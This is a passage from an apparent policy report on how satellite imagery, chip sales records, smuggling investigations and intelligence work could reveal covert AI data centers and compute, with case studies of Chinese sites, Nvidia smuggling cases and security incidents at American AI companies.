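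Colossus also shows how imagery can help check whether a company is complying with its permits. Pictures taken from a chartered airplane showed 35 gas turbines there, exposing the extra ones described in the previous section. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 that the county had allowed by then. The Federation's analyst thinks satellite imagery could have been used for the original count too.

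### When nobody has announced the site

In both cases, the analyst already knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts could find even the largest data centers from imagery alone without a known location, because many of the buildings look generic. This seems to conflict with the results of the classification program mentioned in the previous section, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample.

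Much of the difference probably comes from the number of other buildings that a real search has to cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 200,000 large industrial buildings and 50 of them are secret data centers. A program that recognized all 50 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would produce about 2,000 false leads, or forty for every real one. A small nonprofit would struggle to follow them up. An intelligence service could assign analysts to check each flagged building for power lines and cooling units, and might cut the list to a few dozen in several months. It would still miss any site that put this equipment indoors or inside a working factory.

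Commercial images are also expensive, ranging from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. At the lowest price, photographing all of China once would cost about $140 million, and images sharp enough to count fans could cost billions. A search wouldn't need to cover the whole country, because a large site has to be near a road and a source of power, but the cost still explains why outside groups follow leads from news reports. A government that controls its press can reduce the number of those leads.

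### What outside groups have located in China

Data centers in China are harder to observe from outside because there are fewer public permits and less independent reporting. Only three of the 86 sites in Epoch's database in September 2026 were Chinese, though China has far more AI data centers than that. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of that data, rightly treats the low count as a limit on what open sources can confirm.

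*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial database from the research firm SemiAnalysis that lists more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with a total capacity of over 24 GW, most of which may not be for AI. The paper also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. Some of that spread must come from differing definitions, but it suggests that outsiders knew the total only roughly, even though the industry was building in the open.

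Chinese authorities publish some of the evidence. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026). The local statistics bureau reported that internet data services there used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, an average of about 920 MW. That figure would be hard to get from images, but the government could stop publishing the data at any time.

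The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's campus at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution images of its three zones for *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The zones contain nearly identical three-story buildings. Those in the north zone had only a few cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that the buildings there probably did not house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, four apparently finished buildings had roofs crowded with cooling equipment, enough for an estimated 286 MW of IT power.

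The researchers could also tell which buildings were running. One image seems to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans have colored ghost images because the blades moved in the fraction of a second between the satellite's recordings of different colors. These signs suggest that three of the four buildings were in use. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* used snow as a clue at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing. In December 2025, some of the chillers there had snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a working unit would have melted.

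Estimates of the compute inside are much less certain. Cottier and Bye put the operating part of Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Only part of that estimate comes from the pictures. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity of each building by about 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development zone. The chip types come from estimates of Huawei's sales. The table compares Horinger with two other Chinese sites, including the data center company VNET's campus in Ulanqab (Epoch AI, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*).

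| Site | IT power in use | Likely chips | H100-equivalents | User |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C, some 910B | 81,000 | Probably various |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | ByteDance (speculative) |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | Alibaba (likely) |

Horinger and Zhangbei use almost the same power, yet the estimate for Horinger is two and a half times as high. The gap comes almost entirely from the chips. The H20 is a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. If Zhangbei turned out to contain the same Huawei chips as the VNET campus, and did as much work per megawatt, its estimate would rise from 32,000 to about 94,000. Satellite images could not reveal the mistake, so a state that had secretly obtained better chips would look weaker than it was,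 even to an observer who had found the building and measured its power correctly.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and concluded that only the VNET campus and another Huawei site, at Wuhu, were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They estimate that Colossus 2, the largest American site, has about 14 times Horinger's compute. Their search is useful evidence about China's openly built data centers, but much weaker evidence that China has no larger site elsewhere, because the government encourages companies to build in the hubs and a secret project would have least reason to go there.

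All three sites in the table were public in some form before outsiders measured them. Huawei and VNET held official ceremonies to mark the start of theirs, and Zhangbei belongs to a national program to move computing west. These cases show that analysts can follow a large Chinese site without its owner's help once they know about it, but not how many sites analysts have missed.

Construction times suggest how quickly an observer would have to act. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW data centers in under 12 months. The first building opened about 15 months after land clearing began at the VNET campus, and about 20 months after it began at Horinger. An observer who noticed the clearing and understood it would have most of that time as warning. One who recognized the site only from its finished cooling equipment might have a few months, while workers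 installed the chips.

### Learning who uses a site and for what

The user column is the weakest part of the table. Owners often rent their data centers to other companies, and Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a site, or how much of it they use, even when everything else is clear. This is also true in the United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power under deals whose details are often secret.

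Outsiders usually learn what a site is for from people, if they learn it at all. VNET has said that its Ulanqab campus is meant for large language models, including training. TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the project, says that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference, with no current plans for training. A satellite might confirm that the building exists and is warm, but not whether it is used for training or inference.

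Chinese companies also rent a lot of computing power in other countries. Everlyn and colleagues expect the largest of them to lease almost 4 GW of capacity abroad by 2029, in addition to the hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western cloud companies. Epoch's database already includes a 473 MW site in the Malaysian state of Johor. Pictures of a rented building do little to identify its tenant, whether the building is in Malaysia or Ohio.

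### What better satellites would add

The best images that the public can easily buy have a resolution of about 30 centimeters. That is enough to count the fans on most cooling units, while the Federation of American Scientists considers 50 centimeters sufficient for a data center's main features. Government satellites do better. In 2019 President Trump published a photograph of an Iranian launch pad that independent analysts judged to have a resolution of about 10 centimeters. Physics sets a limit not far below that. A satellite 300 kilometers up, with a mirror 2.4 meters across (the size usually attributed to the large American spy satellites), cannot separate points closer than about

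1.22 × (5 × 10⁻⁷ m) × (3 × 10⁵ m) ÷ 2.4 m ≈ 0.08 m.

Sharper images would help an analyst measure fans and identify equipment models, which might have prevented the error at Fairwater, but they would not show what is inside the building.

More frequent pictures would probably help more. Europe's free Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land every few days, but at ten-meter resolution, which shows little besides clearing and new buildings. For detail, Epoch's team had seven high-resolution images of Horinger, four of the VNET campus and two of Zhangbei, each set spanning more than a year. They had to infer what happened between pictures, and assumed that each VNET building started up three months after its structure was complete. A government with its own satellites could look at a suspect site every clear day, see trucks delivering equipment, and see inside the building before the roof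 went on. The Federation's analyst notes that foundations can reveal how the owner plans to arrange the racks.

Cloud still blocks ordinary cameras. Radar satellites work through cloud and at night, but they show the shapes of structures better than small details like fans. Infrared images, such as those from the satellite that SatVu launched in March 2026, would be a more direct sign of operation than snow or water vapor. Repeated images might show roughly how heavily a site was being used, but the Federation lists this as a subject for future research, and outsiders have published little on how well it would work.

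China has capable satellites too. Chang Guang, a Chinese company, runs a commercial fleet of more than 100, the best of which have a resolution of about half a meter, the Federation's threshold for recognizing a data center's main features. China's military satellites are presumably better. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports that Iran bought a satellite from a Chinese firm and used it to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. The locations of large bases are already known, so this is better evidence that China can watch a known site than that it can find an unknown one. If sixteen chips are enough to train a program that recognizes military equipment, any government should be able to automate searches for data centers, provided it has enough pictures of real ones for training.

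Epoch's free map shows the location, cooling equipment and estimated compute of dozens of large commercial sites in the United States, so Chinese analysts hardly need satellites to find them. A secret American project would be easiest to hide inside one of these sites. The largest by power, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 MW. If the US government secretly rented a tenth of that capacity, it would have about 100 MW, and the campus would look the same from above.

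## What chip sales records and smuggling cases show about hidden chips

A government that hides a data center still has to fill it with chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Besides TSMC, the supply depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory mounted beside the processors. It also depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A newcomer would need many years to replace any of these firms, while thousands of builders can put up the warehouse and substation for a data center. Scher and Thiergart, among others, therefore prefer to track chips.

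Tracking has to start at the factory because chips are easy to move afterwards. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 H100s in these servers weigh roughly 160 tons, and about ten trucks could carry them.

### Chip accounting as a balance

Chip accounting treats the world's chips like stock in a warehouse:

possible hidden chips = chips made − chips retired − chips located.

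Suppose factories have made 10.5 million AI chips and owners have scrapped 500,000, leaving 10 million working chips. If inspectors have located 9.9 million of these, 100,000 are missing. If the missing chips are H100s, there are enough of them for the 130 MW cluster described earlier.

Each number in the balance has some error. With 10 million chips in the world, a 1 percent error in the production figure is 100,000 chips. If the balance shows 100,000 chips missing, the true number could be anywhere from zero to about 200,000. An error of that size could hide 100,000 chips or start a dispute over 100,000 that never existed.

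The number of chips produced should be the easiest to get right, since manufacturers know what they ship, but outsiders have to estimate it. The number retired is harder to check because an owner could report working chips as scrap, and there is little public data on how long chips last. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count every chip available to Chinese users, does not subtract chips that have burned out.

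Chips in transit complicate the last number. If factories ship 10 million a year and each takes two weeks to reach its data center, nearly 400,000 are on the road or in a warehouse at any moment. The delay can be longer in practice, as Epoch AI notes that installation alone can take weeks or months and that Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. An agreement could reduce these errors with serial numbers, a register of owners and on-site counts (covered in a later section). Models of detection, including the one in *AI 2040*, depend heavily on assumptions about how many chips states could then track.

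### What outsiders can infer from sales

Epoch AI's estimates show roughly how much of the balance can be worked out without any cooperation. Its researchers estimate the number of chips sold by dividing chipmakers' reported revenue by estimated prices. They then estimate who owns the chips. Nvidia has told investors that about half its data center revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and financial analysts have estimated how much each one buys. The researchers compare these shares with each company's total spending on equipment and adjust any that look implausible.

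Some owners disclose enough for a direct estimate of how many chips they own. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported 53,000 chips and 70 MW of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 MW a year later. That is 1,472 watts per added chip. From this figure, CoreWeave's later capacity reports and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, Epoch's researchers estimated that CoreWeave owned about 520,000 chips at the end of 2025. As a check, they calculated that the chips in operation should have earned $4.9 billion that year at typical rental prices. CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion.

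At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips totaled about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent of that total. Google alone owned about 5 million. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

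The remaining "other" category holds roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Nvidia made most of the world total, so this category must come to at least 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI thinks most of these chips belong to dozens of smaller cloud companies, along with national AI projects, research laboratories and firms that buy their own. A covert buyer the size of the missing cluster in the example would not stand out, because the category is at least 25 times as large, though there is no reason to think many of its chips are secret.

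These figures also identify the chips' owners but not their locations. The group's separate map of data centers covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so anyone using public data to account for all of it would have to count the rest as unlocated.

Ordinary mistakes can also be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected its failure to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. An inspectorate with more staff would presumably catch such an error sooner, but it would also have to work with data from governments that might want to mislead it.

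### Smuggling as a test

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have tried to evade the rules. Their attempts are the closest thing to a real test of whether a state can notice chips going missing. Smugglers had some advantages, because no register of chips existed and sellers profited from every order. But the investigators' work was also easier in some ways, because selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can call them. A government supplying its own secret project would not need to advertise.

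IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early think tank study, judged that smuggling was limited but might grow. It did grow, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock, which is three times the error in the worked example.

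The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the public allegations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, reduces the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and then divides by the share of smuggling that comes to light. The researchers couldn't measure that share directly, so they assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that it was most likely around 25 percent and could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. For every smuggled chip that comes to light, three more go undetected if the share is 25 percent, and nine more if it is 10 percent. This method gives a central figure of 530,000.

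The other method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Its central estimate is 700,000 chips. The two methods' results are fairly close, but ranges this wide were likely to overlap anyway.

ChinaTalk's estimate for the same period is 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates only partly confirm each other, because both borrow from an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk's figure is also sensitive to single cases. Its central estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case, described below.

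Customs data provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is equivalent to about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. Some of the servers may have had no AI chips, and customs records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Still, the comparison requires few resources and no informant, provided the importing country publishes honest figures.

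### How the largest cases came to light

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the alleged total. The larger involves employees of Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, accuses three people of secretly sending servers to China. According to Converge Digest, the alleged scheme involved $2.5 billion of purchases in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. Epoch's researchers estimate the full amount would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. One smuggling ring may therefore have handled enough hardware for a very large covert project.

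Prosecutors say a group accused of smuggling Nvidia chips set up dummy servers for inspectors to find after the real ones had left for China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the dummies passed American inspections. A counting method that relies on seeing the servers would have recorded the missing chips as present.

Comparing the orders with the buyer's power supply might have worked better. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) identifies the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok, and notes that its servers would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts, which was good reason to ask where the servers were going. The US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to OBON well before the charges became public, so some of the delay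 was probably the time needed to build a case.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, which is generally legal. It imported at least 136,000 chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, without saying how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

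This audit was a small-scale test of chip accounting, and it failed to locate 37 percent of the chips even though Nvidia had made them and knew who had bought them. Nvidia's later account implies that most of the missing chips were in storage and had not been diverted, but if that account is wrong, Nvidia missed a large diversion twice.

Later evidence has made the innocent explanation harder to accept. In November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips turned up in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026). Gigabyte, which built the rack, said it had shipped it to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026). On December 8, American prosecutors added a defendant to the Supermicro case and alleged that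 the group had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Epoch had treated the two cases as separate, so it may have counted some chips twice.

The total could also be too low. Grunewald cites a report in The Information in which two people who know the former executive said she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China through Chinese companies. That is more than all the chips in Epoch's list of cases, although nobody has said how much the two counts overlap.

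Smaller cases came to light in more varied ways. In a plea deal covering 1,776 chips, one dealer admitted to smuggling. Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, though Moonshot disputes this. For its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), the research group C4ADS searched Chinese procurement contracts and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, often as single items in large mixed orders. Such records can evidently expose even tiny purchases, but only if buyers keep publishing them.

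### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's advanced chips were reaching China illegally, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smuggling was taking place. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia hardware after that date, according to Bloomberg findings reported in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

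Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules but said it could not control how its chips move through the supply chain. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia now has a tracking technology, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect it. Huang had commercial and legal reasons to say he knew little, so his testimony is weak evidence about what Nvidia could have found out. It is better evidence that a seller may not investigate thoroughly, which matters for any agreement that relies on manufacturers to report where their chips go.

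### How much was missed, and for how long

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling went unnoticed. Even if all the public allegations are true, they cover at most 43 percent of the smuggling under Epoch's central estimate, 18 percent at the top of its range, and nearly all of it at the bottom. These figures count only public allegations, and American agencies may well know of more smuggling.

The delays in catching smugglers are easier to establish. Megaspeed began importing chips in 2023, and the US government was investigating it by 2024, so officials became suspicious within about a year. But imports continued for at least another year, and the Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation only in November 2026 (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026)). In the Supermicro case, roughly two years passed between the first purchases and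 the charges. A training run takes months, so a covert project supplied this way could have finished several runs before anyone proved where its chips had gone.

Investigators have also learned much more about how chips left the supply chain than about where they are now. The Shanghai rack held 72 chips. For most of the other smuggled chips, the public record doesn't show where in China they are, or whether they sit together in a large cluster or in small lots across hundreds of companies. The dealers' typical orders were for a few hundred chips, which suggests that many are scattered. A shortfall of several hundred thousand chips would be a serious warning to another state worried about a secret project, but that state would still have to find the chips.

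### Chips made in China

Nvidia's sales records don't cover the chips that China makes for itself. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have produced about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei accounts for 700,000 of these, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with 470,000 much weaker chips, which amount to 70,500 H100-equivalents. The table gives ChinaTalk's full estimate of the compute available to Chinese users.

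| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A colleague at ChinaTalk worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but the errors are large enough that it could be partly luck.

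The high and low estimates for Chinese-made chips differ by 540,000 H100-equivalents, more than five times the size of the missing cluster in the worked example. The difference comes from uncertainty about both how many chips were made and how Huawei's compare with Nvidia's. ChinaTalk considers the estimate more reliable than the one for smuggling because it draws on company reports and share prospectuses. That is reasonable for commercial sales, but a company that made chips for a secret government customer would presumably leave them out of its prospectus.

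Outsiders can still roughly estimate the most chips China could make, because Chinese factories depend on foreign suppliers for equipment and, for now, high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. A few percent of Nvidia's output is probably still several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year. That would leave China far behind in total compute but with more than enough to supply a large hidden site.

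### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own total. On April 21, 2026, Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, announced that the country's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second) at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). Another official report had put the figure at 1,590 EFLOPS three months earlier, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

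This number can't be compared directly with supercomputer rankings. TOP500 ranks single machines by a standard test that uses the 64-bit numbers scientific simulations need. The Chinese figure adds up AI hardware across the whole country, almost certainly at its rated speed with shorter numbers. An H100's peak speed is about fifteen times higher with 16-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and no chip reaches its peak in real work. The Chinese figure is about a thousand times the 1.8 EFLOPS reached by El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the TOP500 list in 2025, but this doesn't mean that China has the equivalent of a thousand El Capitans. *智能算力服务研究报告（2026年）* (2026), a report on AI computing services by the government institute CAICT, explains that China's official statistics treat supercomputing as a separate category.

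A comparison with H100s makes more sense, but the announcement doesn't specify the number format. If the ministry counted 16-bit operations, 1,882 EFLOPS is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. If it counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, the total is about 950,000. The 16-bit figure is close to the 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China that ChinaTalk's estimates imply. It is unclear whether the ministry included smuggled, idle or military-owned chips.

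The official total could become more useful if an agreement required China to break it down by site and chip model, because other states could then compare the entries with satellite images and sales records. A single national figure is too coarse for such checks. If the total measures 16-bit performance, 100,000 H100s would add 100 EFLOPS to it, about a third of the increase China reported for the first three months of 2026.

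## What spies, intercepts and insiders reveal about AI projects

An observer who has found a data center and estimated how many chips it holds still doesn't know what the owner is doing with them. The staff know, and the site's computers keep records. A foreign intelligence service can get this information by recruiting an employee, intercepting messages or breaking into a network. American AI companies have lost secrets to employees and hackers, but there is much less public evidence about whether anyone could infiltrate a secret government project.

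### What only inside access can show

Large clusters use a program called a scheduler, which assigns chips to jobs and keeps a log. A few weeks of logs might show that 50,000 chips worked on one training run while the rest served customers. An analyst could then calculate that run's compute and compare it with a legal limit.

| Question | What outsiders can see | Who or what inside could answer it |
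| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the cluster train models or serve users? | Little, unless they can meter its power | Scheduler logs; the engineers who run it |
| How capable is the newest model? | Released models and published tests | Internal test results; researchers |
| What methods does it use? | Papers, which may leave out the best ideas | Research code; researchers |
| What does the government want it for? | The owner's identity and any military links | Planning documents; senior officials |

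An analyst could not judge how strong a model is from compute figures alone. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a long list of what outsiders don't know even about American companies. It includes how the companies divide their compute between training, experiments and customers, and how far their internal models surpass the ones they have released. IFP adds that outsiders still poorly understand how much reinforcement learning improves a model. An analyst with a Chinese laboratory's scheduler logs would therefore also want its test results.

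Intent is even harder to establish, because the same model can write software for a bank or look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid. The engineers who train it may not know how their government plans to use it, and the government may not have decided.

### Espionage and leaks at American AI companies

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026, that American agencies had not kept up with Chinese efforts to steal AI technology. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American firms. Defense One's account of the hearing, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), does not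 mention any witness naming an AI company that a foreign service had penetrated. The testimony is therefore much better evidence of what experienced people fear than of what China has obtained.

A criminal case provides firmer evidence. In January 2026 a jury convicted Leon Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Feith told the same committee at a later hearing, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that Ding had stolen over 2,000 pages of Google's confidential AI material while quietly setting up a Chinese company. Most of the files described the chips and software of Google's AI supercomputers. They would have helped a rival build a cluster, but revealed little about what Google's models could do. Prosecutors said Ding began copying files in May 2022, and Google noticed only in December 2023.

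*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, makes the broadest claim, that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier AI laboratory in the United States. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centers with former special forces soldiers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, the parameters that make up a finished model. One researcher described a running joke that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying.

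These people were in a position to know about weak security, but some were whistleblowers trying to get it fixed, and Harris and Harris were arguing for much stricter protection. Harris and Harris redacted parts of their report and did not document a theft of weights that readers could check. The public cases they list are Ding's, phishing emails to OpenAI staff, and the theft of a Microsoft key that opened customers' data. They also warn that Chinese-made parts in American data centers could be used for surveillance, a vulnerability that a Chinese intelligence service may or may not have exploited.

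Two incidents in 2026 show how much outsiders could learn about one AI company. In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, which also exposed some internal plans (OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026)). In April, members of an online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials and details from a data breach at another company, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They could use the model and so learn its capabilities, but Anthropic found no sign that they had reached its own systems.

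The intrusion that Anthropic confirmed in October went further into the company. Cathedral, a months-old American security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic under a program that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. In less than 12 hours, the agents got in through other companies' business software and reached sales, personnel and IT systems. According to Cathedral's draft report, as described in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), they could see salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic said the agents never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 adds in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) that they did reach some customers' contact details and basic account records.

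Anthropic disputes how serious this was. It said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, and that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. A Trump administration official was more worried, saying that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Tangermann also mentions the arrest that month of a man accused of bugging an executive conference room at OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has publicly shown that he was working for a government.

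Cathedral's haul would have been more useful to someone trying to detect a project than to a thief. A thief wants the weights, and those of a model with a trillion parameters fill about two terabytes at the usual precision. Companies guard them closely and can watch for transfers of that size. A monitor might need only one sentence from a meeting transcript or staff message, giving the date of the next training run and the number of chips. Job offers could also reveal a new team before it had produced anything.

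Even so, Anthropic is a company that sells to the public and buys ordinary office software. A secret government project could keep its computers off the internet, manage its own personnel records, and ban phones from the building. None of these cases tests whether a foreign service could get past such measures.

### What Washington seems to know about foreign AI

The usual example of poor monitoring is the reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Katrina Mulligan, an OpenAI executive who works with military and intelligence officials, said the release jarred both the US government and OpenAI (Washington Times, 2025). By her account, OpenAI had told senior officials before releasing its own first reasoning model that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up in about five months, so the estimate was accurate, but OpenAI had not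 expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

DeepSeek had not hidden its work and had put a preview of the model online two months earlier, so the surprise looks more like a failure to pay attention to public information than a failure of spying. The evidence about the government is also secondhand, since Mulligan was speaking for a company. Still, agencies that overlook an open project would presumably do worse with a hidden one.

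Michael Kuiken, who sits on a commission that advises Congress on China, said in May 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he added, according to The Washington Times. He was recommending a cautious assumption and did not claim to know of a hidden model.

In June 2025 the private intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, published the addresses, operating status and computing capacity of 207 Chinese AI data centers, along with the main organizations behind them. One of the data centers, about 30 yards underwater off Hainan, runs assistants based on DeepSeek's models. Strider also traced ties between the companies involved and the Chinese military. Open records can sometimes show what a site is for, at least when its operators publicize its purpose.

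Much less official information is public. Congress gave American intelligence agencies about $106 billion in 2024, but the government publishes only broad totals, so outsiders can't tell how much goes to watching foreign AI. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, the agencies judged that China wants to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030, but that judgment concerns China's aims rather than particular clusters. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report on Chinese AI models with an annex about the developer Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and a separate classified annex. The government evidently knows more than it publishes, but outsiders can't judge how much more.

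IFP thinks the agencies should do better, and wants the NSA, CIA and FBI to move their specialists in Chinese technology into one organization with shared offices and computer systems. The organization's targets would include Chinese regulators, executives, research leaders and companies that provide IT services to laboratories. Analysts would see raw intercepts and agents' reports, and watch for signs that a Chinese project posed an imminent risk. The proposal implies that this material is now scattered among agencies. But IFP cites no Chinese project that the agencies missed, so its call for reform is limited evidence of how well they perform now.

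IFP also wants the agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large quantities of compute and what they use it for, much as the agencies already track nuclear material. It reasons that inspection devices work only at sites the inspectors know about. If governments made a deal before such devices were ready, intelligence agencies would probably have to do most of the checking.

### Watching an open society and a closed one

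Chinese intelligence has several advantages in watching American AI companies. The companies' employees travel, change jobs, publish research and talk to friends at rival firms. Harris and Harris found Silicon Valley gossip "surprisingly reliable" for predicting what the companies would do next. Chinese services can also spy on them without the constitutional limits that American agencies face. One former researcher told Harris and Harris that companies were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the American government. Harris and Harris suggest that Beijing may at times know more than Washington about OpenAI's latest advances. This is an inference from interviews, but it is plausible for any company that tells its own government little.

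But it would be a mistake to treat every employee with Chinese ties as a source. Harris and Harris stress the large number of Chinese nationals in American laboratories, but many are there because they are among the best researchers in the field. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at the June 2026 hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

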